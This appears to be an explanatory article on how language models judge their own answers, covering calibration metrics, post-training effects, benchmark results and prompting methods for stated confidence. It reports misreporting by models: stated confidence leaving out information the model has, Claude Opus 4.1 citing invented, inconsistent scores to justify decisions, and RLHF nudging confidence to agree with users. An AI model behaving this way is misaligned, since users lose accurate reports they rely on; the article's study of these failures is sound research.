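# Improving language models' self-assessment with prompts and token probabilities

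## What a confidence score is and how it is graded

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answers questions by generating text a small piece at a time. Some of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads much like a right one. Research on model self-assessment tries to give each answer a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Psychologists call the human version of this ability metacognition, which Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, define as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. Applied to a model here, the word means only the model's assessment of whether its answers are right and does not imply consciousness.

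Someone who asks a model when a small museum opened, and can't look up the date, has only the wording of the answer to judge it by, and wording is a poor guide. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all old by now. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the participants' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60 at separating right answers from wrong ones. Scores computed from the models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

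So the model has some information about its own reliability that its ordinary text leaves out. Two methods can reveal more of it without retraining the model. A prompt can instruct the model to state its confidence, reconsider it, or act on it by declining to answer. Alternatively, software outside the model can compute a score from the probabilities the model assigned to the text it wrote.

### Where the number comes from

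Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers who request these probabilities usually receive their logarithms, called log-probabilities. A token with a probability of 100% has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values. In an example from OpenAI's programming guide *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o mini had to classify a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as technology, politics, sports or art. The token "Art" had a log-probability of −0.028, or a probability of 97.2%, and "Sports" had −4.278, or 1.4%.

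An answer of several tokens has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question $x$ and on the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Programmers prefer to work with logarithms because they turn the product into a sum. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has probability 0.36. Each extra token can only lower this figure, so a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to take $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens. In this example it is 0.71. Any score computed from token probabilities in this way is a token confidence.

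A high probability means that the model was very likely to write those tokens in that place. In another example from its guide, OpenAI gave a model an article about Ada Lovelace and asked whether the article contained enough information to answer a question that it covered only in part. The model replied "True" with a probability of 99.6%. The guide rightly notes that this is certainty about the classification, which may still be wrong.

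Stated confidence takes a shorter route: the model writes "80%" or "I'm fairly sure" in its reply. The statement is itself a string of tokens, produced in the same way as the rest of the text, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to agree with the token probabilities. (Whether a hedge in words matches how consistently the model repeats the claim is a separate property, faithfulness, and it doesn't measure accuracy.)

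Sampling agreement scores an answer by how often it recurs when the model is asked the same question repeatedly. The answers can differ between runs because the software can pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If seven out of ten replies give the same year, the score is 0.7. Replies that mean the same thing, such as "Britain" and "the UK", should count as the same answer. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, use a second model to group equivalent answers. Steyvers and Peters point to a parallel in psychology, a theory that people's sense of certainty arises from how consistently candidate answers come to mind. One drawback, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, is that the score's precision depends on the number of samples. With five samples,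 the share of the most common answer can take only five values.

Only token confidence needs access to the probabilities. Stated confidence and sampling agreement need only text, so anyone with a chat window can use them, although sampling multiplies the computation by the number of runs. Providers do not always make the probabilities available. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had relied on log-probabilities to score answers reported losing them after moving to gpt-5-mini. Another replied that OpenAI had not offered them for any "reasoning" model (one that generates a long working-out before it answers) since o1-preview. A later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, suggests that availability varies by model, since a request that worked on gpt-5.4 ran into trouble on gpt-5.4-mini. These are users' reports, not official documentation,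 but they show why a method that needs only text has an advantage even if its scores are worse.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A result about one kind of score does not carry over to another.

### Getting the level right and getting the order right

Steyvers and Peters distinguish two properties of the confidence scores that accompany a model's answers. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model gives 75% confidence on many answers, it is calibrated when 75% of those answers are right, overconfident when fewer are, and underconfident when more are. Metacognitive sensitivity is how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Computer scientists mostly call this discrimination.

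A toy example shows how much the two can differ. Three imaginary models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and Model B gives every answer 0.6. Model C gives its six right answers 0.95 and its four wrong ones 0.85.

To grade confidence scores, a researcher needs the confidence for each answer and a mark of right or wrong. The marks are easy to get for multiple choice and short factual questions. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had both people and a language model mark 336 trivia answers, and the two agreed on 97% of them. But people often ask for longer replies, such as essays or advice, where many different answers would be acceptable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard the definition of "right" (and of "confidence") for such replies as an open problem.

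**Expected calibration error.** Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, for every confidence level $p$, answers given confidence $p$ are right with probability $p$. Nobody can check this exactly on finite data, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share precisely the same value. The usual way round is to sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and to compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

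$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. A lower ECE is better. All ten of Model A's answers fall into one bin, with accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.9, so its ECE is 0.30. Model B's answers also share one bin, but its accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Model C's answers fill two bins. The higher-confidence bin holds the six right answers (accuracy 1, confidence 0.95, gap 0.05), and the other holds the four wrong ones (accuracy 0, confidence 0.85, gap 0.85). Model C's ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, the worst of the three.

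Model B is perfect by this measure, but it doesn't help the person with the museum leaflet, who will see 0.6 next to the year and every other answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same constant 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that always predicting the average accuracy can push ECE towards zero. A fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence scores have become better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

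ECE also has two smaller faults. First, its value depends on the choice of bins. With five equal-width bins instead of ten, all of Model C's answers fall in the top bin and its ECE drops from 0.37 to 0.31. Second, because the formula takes absolute values, ECE doesn't show whether the error comes from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture of both.

**Brier score.** The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

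$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is again better. Model A gets 0.33, Model B 0.24 and Model C about 0.29. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities get the best expected score. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and gets confidence $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the penalty is smallest at $p = q$.

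The Brier score reflects both properties, so it is useful as a single summary but doesn't show which property is responsible for a poor score. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into parts for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty part depends only on how many answers are right, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. The calibration part measures the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. The resolution part, which is subtracted, measures how far accuracy differs between answers with different confidence. Model A scores 0.09 − 0 + 0.24, Model B 0 − 0 + 0.24, and Model C 0.29 − 0.24 + 0.24. Model C has the highest resolution possible on these questions, but its poor calibration more than cancels the benefit.

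**AUROC.** The standard measure of order alone is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The name comes from a graph that nobody needs in order to understand the number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, bet that the right one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. With $n_+$ right answers, $n_-$ wrong ones, and a tie counted as half a win:

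$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(s_i^+ > s_j^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i^+ = s_j^-)\Bigr]$$

Each $s_i^+$ is the confidence of a right answer, each $s_j^-$ that of a wrong one, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Model C gives the right answer higher confidence in all 24 and scores 1. Models A and B give both answers the same confidence in every pair. Each tie counts as half a point, so they score 0.5, the same as guessing. The formula that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, and read literally it would give Models A and B a score of 0. Ties are common with coarse scores such as sampling agreement, so how they are counted can change results.

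| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

ECE and the Brier score both rank Model B above Model C, but AUROC ranks C above B. Researchers disagree about which measure to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense find AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the confidence scores match how often the answers are correct. Yona and colleagues advise moving away from ECE because it averages over all the answers, which hides a failure to pick out the wrong ones.

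Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends largely on who is using the score. Someone who sees only one answer from Model C, scored 0.85, will think it is probably right when it is wrong, so for that person calibration matters most. Someone with many graded answers from Model C would soon notice that answers scored 0.95 are right and those scored 0.85 are wrong, and could correct the scores with a simple fitted function. A function can't do the same for Model B, because it would turn ten identical scores into ten identical outputs. Bad calibration can often be fixed from outside the model, but a score that lacks discrimination doesn't contain the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

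AUROC is harder to interpret when the models being compared differ in accuracy. Psychologists have long worried that people may look better at judging their own answers just because they are better at the task. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews measures from signal detection theory that try to remove this effect. One measure, meta-*d′*, estimates how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and researchers divide it by *d′*, which measures ability at the task itself. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information that went into the answers. These methods usually need restricted answer formats, which makes them harder to apply to free text, and AUROC remains more common.

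### Keeping only the confident answers

Discrimination is useful in selective answering, where the system gives the answers in which its confidence is highest and withholds the rest or sends them to a person. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If Model C answers only its six most confident questions, its risk is zero. If it answers eight, two are wrong and the risk is 25%. At full coverage the risk is 40%. For Models A and B the expected risk is 40% at every level of coverage, because each model gives all its answers the same score and the system can only drop answers at random. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) plots this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve, and other researchers plot the same information as accuracy against the share of questions rejected.

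Real scores fall somewhere between B and C, and using them to filter out wrong answers can discard many correct ones, even at an AUROC of 0.8, which sounds respectable. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers along with the wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still lost about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. These percentages would change with the shape of the confidence distribution. In their review of published results on realistic factual questions, most methods had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85.

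AUROC also doesn't show where in the ranking the mistakes fall. In the earlier example of ten answers with six right, one score might place a wrong answer at the top, then the six right ones, then the other three wrong ones. Another might place four right answers at the top, then two wrong, one right, two wrong and one right. Both scores rank a wrong answer above a right one in 6 of the 24 pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But a user who keeps the four most confident answers gets one error from the first ranking and none from the second. For this reason, Yona and colleagues ask researchers to publish the whole curve of useful answers kept against errors let through, so that readers can find the error rate they will accept and see how many useful answers are kept at that rate.

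## How well models judge their own answers without help

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This stage usually includes instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that human raters prefer. Pretrained models are surprisingly good at one kind of self-assessment, but post-training tends to make them worse at it.

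### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave multiple-choice questions to four pretrained Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, meaning that these probabilities closely matched how often the answers were right. This held even on TruthfulQA, a somewhat adversarial set of questions. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and improved further when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

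Pretraining gives good reason to expect language models to be calibrated on multiple-choice questions. It penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is a proper scoring rule, so a model that has learned its task well should give calibrated probabilities to tokens. When the options are lettered, the whole answer is one token, so its probability should be calibrated too.

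The good result depends on that format. Without visible options, a model has to divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues also tried replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Giving it twenty solved examples didn't help. With concrete options, a model only has to weigh them against one another. It can do that well and still be poor at judging whether any of them is right. (The largest model did do well when the researchers showed it one proposed answer and asked whether it was true, except near the extremes, where it was overconfident.)

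As a quick extra experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested models that had gone through RLHF. Their calibration looked very poor. But the researchers could largely repair it on three different tests by adjusting a single number, the temperature $T$, which flattens the probabilities when it is above 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of $T = 2.5$ throughout, which turns a 95% to 5% split between two options into about 76% to 24%. With two options, this flattening never changes how answers rank by probability, so its success as a repair suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's probabilities without destroying the information in them. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

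Later work supports the general pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it follows one model, Mistral-7B, through its training. The pretrained model and a version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This fits the explanation above, since direct preference optimization, unlike the earlier training, does not use a proper scoring rule, but the evidence comes from one family of small models. The paper also measured the probability of an answer's meaning rather than of a letter. On that measure, even pretrained models with under a billion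 parameters were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning. Perhaps the smaller models in the Anthropic study had trouble with the lettered format rather than with calibration itself.

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy can also differ greatly from one generation to the next. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the token probabilities that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their chosen answers on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of about 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

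Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute part of the problem to incentives. Most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who train for high scores therefore end up rewarding confident guesses. The two researchers add that RLHF can make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

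### Stated confidence on very hard questions

For newer models, the most useful series of figures concerns stated confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Each model had to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. The paper's calibration error is similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, uses the same calculation.

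When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025, every model tested had a calibration error above 70%. By 2026 the leading models' errors had fallen to between 38% and 51%, according to two copies of the exam's Wikipedia article that reproduce Scale AI's results from February and May.

Much of this large apparent improvement in self-assessment follows from the rise in accuracy. If a model gave 100% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would be the share of answers it got wrong. The last column of the table gives that share, which is 100 minus the accuracy.

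| Model | Results from | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if confidence were always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 2025 | 2.7 | 89 | 97.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | 4.1 | 84 | 95.9 |
| o1 | January 2025 | 8.0 | 83 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6 | 49 | 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2 | 47 | 63.8 |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6 | 50 | 59.4 |
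| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of these models, but its stated confidence was barely better calibrated than if it had claimed certainty about every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro had similar accuracy and was clearly better calibrated. So more capable models are not necessarily better at judging their own answers, and the differences between developers are large.

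These figures probably overstate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple choice, had done worse on average than guessing), which selects for questions where a plausible answer is wrong. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because some confident correct answers are marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's own team partly replicated the finding. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many of the questions and retested Gemini 3 Pro. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the questions that needed revision, the error fell from 74% to 45%. But the 49% error on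 the corrected exam is still only about three points lower than if the model had claimed complete certainty on every question.

A low calibration error also doesn't mean that a model makes few mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, so its calibration error is zero.

Comparisons with people help show whether the exam is too harsh. *GRACE* (2025) used quiz questions whose clues appear one at a time, so a player can answer early or wait. Its measure penalizes confident wrong guesses, and more heavily when few human players have found the answer yet. The best human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, up to GPT-5, with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school pupils. Most of the models scored well below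 the human averages in metacognition, though the best model beat people on the benchmark as a whole. However, the metacognition score averages the calibration of stated confidence with a test of whether models can list the facts they used and a questionnaire in which they rate themselves.

### Testing confidence through choices

A badly calibrated confidence statement can have several causes. The model may have no internal information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It may have that information but produce a number that doesn't reflect it. Or it may have the information but fail to act on it, for example by answering a question it should have passed to someone else. A prompt might help with the last two problems, but it can't recover information the model never had.

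Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to avoid relying on self-reported confidence by borrowing a method from research on animals. A monkey can't state its confidence, but it can skip a trial when it is unsure. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, without having to rate its confidence. The aim is to maximize the team's number of right answers.

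Before the game, each model took a baseline test on the same questions, so Ackerman knew which ones it could answer. The game prompt then listed 50 other questions and showed which ones the teammate had got right. A model that can judge its own knowledge should answer the questions it got right at baseline and pass the others to the teammate. It should also delegate more to a strong teammate than to a weak one.

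The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Ackerman used each set in both multiple-choice and short-answer form to separate the effects of subject and format. This gave four question sets for 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

A model could do well in the game without consulting anything like confidence. Long questions full of symbols look hard, and a model could pass them on for that reason alone. Ackerman therefore measured the partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, which is the correlation that remains after removing whatever other variables can predict. For a single control variable $z$, the formula is:

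$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose that correctness $x$ and the decision to answer $y$ have a correlation of 0.4, and that each has a correlation of 0.5 with how easy the question looks. Controlling for how easy the question looks gives a partial correlation of (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2, so it accounts for half of the apparent self-knowledge.

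Ackerman controlled for several such features at once: the question's length, its share of non-alphabetic characters, its subject, and either the difficulty people had assigned it (for GPQA) or the type of answer required (for SimpleQA). For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, and controlled for this estimate of how hard the question is for people in general.

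Many models still had a statistically significant partial correlation, though few had one on all four question sets. Newer models tended to have higher correlations, but the highest for any model on any set was 0.3, so correctness accounted for at most 9% of the variation in decisions that the controls left unexplained.

This measure is deliberately strict. A model can use its internal confidence perfectly and still score badly if that confidence is a poor guide to correctness. So for models with available token probabilities, Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the answer options at baseline:

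$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and highest when all options are equally likely. The test is then whether the model keeps the questions on which its probabilities were concentrated, regardless of whether it answered them correctly. On this measure the best model reached nearly 0.5, and most models had significant correlations on both multiple-choice sets. Ackerman didn't calculate entropy for short answers, because their wording varies too much.

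Models have some information about their own uncertainty and partly act on it. But they also rely heavily on how hard a question looks, often more than on their own uncertainty, and they misjudge some signs of difficulty. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance by the model. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at answering them.

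Some models are also reluctant to delegate. Nearly all delegated more when the teammate was better, but some kept answering for themselves even when the record showed a teammate with 100% accuracy. The non-thinking version of GPT-5 was the most extreme case, and OpenAI's models had a significant bias towards answering in all but one of Ackerman's tests. Ackerman suspects this bias comes from post-training. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, delegated too much in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same project. The pattern was much the same when models had no teammate and could pass instead, so misjudging the teammate can't be the whole explanation.

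Because of these habits, the models lost most of the benefit that their self-knowledge could have brought. A team that divides its questions sensibly should beat both of its members. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most cases the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone. This is the best evidence that models fail to act on information available to them, though part of the loss has a different source. When models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their baseline answers, so their confidence may also have changed with the prompt.

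Ackerman's Second Chance Game instead tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman shows the model a baseline question again without its earlier answer, tells it that the answer was wrong, and instructs it to choose another. To do this deliberately, the model has to work out what it would have said. Since any new prompt changes some answers by accident, Ackerman compares the results with those from a neutral version, in which the model is told that its earlier response was lost in transmission. A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game gains 30 of the 80 percentage points available, for a score of 0.375.

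Many recent models changed their answers more often in the game, but the best achieved only about half of the possible increase. A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. These three don't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model that gained from delegating. In the interim report, GPT-4o had done better than GPT-4.1 at judging its confidence. The ability to tell whether an answer is right seems to be separate from the ability to predict what the answer will be.

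### How much information is there to use?

A model can't judge its answers well from a weak signal, even if it uses that signal perfectly. In Ackerman's baseline tests, the probability of the model's top answer had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75 for telling right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so at the low end these probabilities contain no information for a prompt to bring out. These were hard questions, and the older models that Steyvers and colleagues tested did a little better on easier ones, so the amount of usable information depends on the questions as well as the model. Token probabilities are also only a proxy for the information a model has. They come from its last layer, and earlier layers could contain information that they don't reflect.

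Researchers disagree about whether models can consult their internal states at all. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* A model's report about itself must depend on internal states that an observer couldn't infer from the input alone, which they call privileged access. The report must also come from a representation of the model's own processing, not merely from the processing itself. They then re-examined several experiments that seemed to show introspection.

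In one of these, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's internal activity while it read them, showed the model some labelled examples, and found that it could predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that had access only to the numerical codes of the input words, before the model had processed them in context. For labels based on the main patterns in the model's activity, the classifiers did at least as well as the model. When they instead based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the model's activity, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the most common label.

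Singh and colleagues also revisited an experiment in which Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had altered their internal activity. They used four open models, because they couldn't access Claude's internals, and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported this as internal tampering, which suggests they had noticed something unusual but couldn't tell where it came from.

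Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far doesn't establish metacognitive monitoring, though their experiments don't cover the Delegate Game. Ackerman partly addresses their objection with controls that remove the most obvious clues in the input, but acknowledges that these controls can't remove clues nobody thought to measure.

The second condition is stricter than necessary for someone who just wants a useful score, because a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones is valuable however the model arrives at it. Privileged access matters more in practice. Suppose a model is asked when a museum opened and judges its answer only by how the question looks. It will give low confidence if the museum is obscure, even if it learned the right date, and high confidence if the museum is famous, even if it learned the wrong one. Its scores could still have a respectable AUROC, because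 obscure questions are harder on average. But they would fail on questions where appearances are misleading, and a user has no other way to spot those errors.

### When the stated number leaves the information out

Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, these ratings correlated more strongly with the question's surface features, and less strongly with the entropy of the models' answers, than the decisions in the game did. The decisions therefore carried information that the stated confidence lacked, which is fairly direct evidence that the models failed to report information they had.

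Models' explanations were no more reliable. When Ackerman allowed Claude Opus 4.1 to explain its choices, the model often cited its score on the earlier questions, although the prompt gave no feedback on its answers. It put that score at 22% in one explanation and 64% in another, apparently to suit the decision it was about to make. Still, models do sometimes admit ignorance. Ackerman cites a medical study by Griot and colleagues (2025) for this, although its title is *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning*.

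Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked inside two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to find what inflates their stated confidence. Each model first answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation, changing only the answer to the correct one. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers over low ones in each version. To trace the inflation, they used the cases where the model favoured high numbers for its own wrong answer and substituting the correct answer sharply reduced that preference.

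They traced this difference to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers of the network. In Qwen, fewer than 0.6% of the possible connections reproduced most of the effect, and removing them from the full network eliminated 75% to 79% of it. Eight of Qwen's ten most important components on one question set were also in the top ten on the other two. Because the mechanism is largely the same across subjects, it looks more like a general tendency to give high numbers than separate misjudgements about facts.

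Changing those components while the model rated its confidence greatly reduced its expected calibration error (ECE). On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 at the best setting, without retraining. Llama's fell from 0.570 to 0.018 when the researchers replaced the components' activity with a fixed average.

This supports the idea that some of the overconfidence arises when the model produces the number, after it has already answered. It doesn't show that the model had an accurate estimate to begin with, and Zhao and colleagues stress that their measure tracks stated confidence, not the model's underlying uncertainty. Llama's results are another reason for caution. Its best ECE, 0.018, came with a Brier score of 0.161, while a gentler adjustment had a worse ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. Since the answers were the same in both cases, the fixed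 average probably brought confidence down to the right level but made it less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

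## Asking the model to state its confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one in the prompt. The model can give its confidence with the answer or after it, for one answer or several, and as a number or a phrase. In some experiments, these choices changed the calibration error more than the choice of model did.

### The main prompt designs

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) contains templates for most of the designs that researchers still use. In the most direct one, the user asks the model for only its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. For example, if the question is when a small museum opened, the model might reply with "1912" and "0.95".

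In the two-turn version, you first ask only for the guess. Once the model has replied "1912", you ask in a second message for the probability that this guess is correct. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) separated the two steps further with a method they call self-probing. They asked for the confidence in a new chat that contained the question and the proposed answer but didn't mark the answer as the model's own. They did this because people often find it easier to spot other people's mistakes than their own.

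Another template has the model give several guesses, each with a probability. The model might assign 0.6 to 1912, 0.2 to 1921, 0.1 to 1908 and 0.05 to 1931. The software keeps the guess with the highest probability. The answer is still 1912, but the stated confidence is 0.6 instead of 0.95.

The model can also state its confidence in phrases instead of numbers. It gives its guess and picks a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" through "Likely" to "Almost no chance". Someone then has to assign a probability to each phrase. Tian and colleagues took these probabilities from a social media survey with 123 respondents. They also tried using the share of answers given with each phrase that were correct, which requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

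### Why considering alternatives might help

Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where experiments had shown that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before answering. Something similar could happen in a model, because each token it writes depends on the text before it. If that text includes 1921 and 1908 as well as 1912, it contains plausible alternatives to 1912 that would be missing if the model had made only one guess.

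A simpler explanation is also possible: only one of the four years can be right, so their probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 1. A model that gives 1912 a probability of 0.95 has only 0.05 left for the rest. Nothing imposes this limit when the model gives one guess at a time. Podolak and Verma (2025) point out in *Read Your Own Mind* that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and then, on a second run, a different answer with 95%.

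The templates offer some evidence for the simpler explanation. In the one-turn version, the model writes the probability of its first guess before its second guess, so it has no alternatives to read yet. In the two-turn version, it writes all its guesses before any probabilities. If calibration depended on reading the alternatives, the two-turn version should work better. But with four guesses, gpt-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) was worse calibrated in the two-turn version on two of the three question sets, and only slightly better on the third.

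If listing several guesses helps mainly because the model divides the probability among them, it should lower the model's confidence but may not make that confidence better at identifying wrong answers.

### The first large comparison

Tian and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. They compared stated confidence with "label probability", which they estimated by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They used this method because many providers did not offer token probabilities. The paper's best-known conclusion, that stated confidence is often better calibrated than a model's own probabilities, is therefore based on a comparison with agreement among sampled answers, not with token probabilities.

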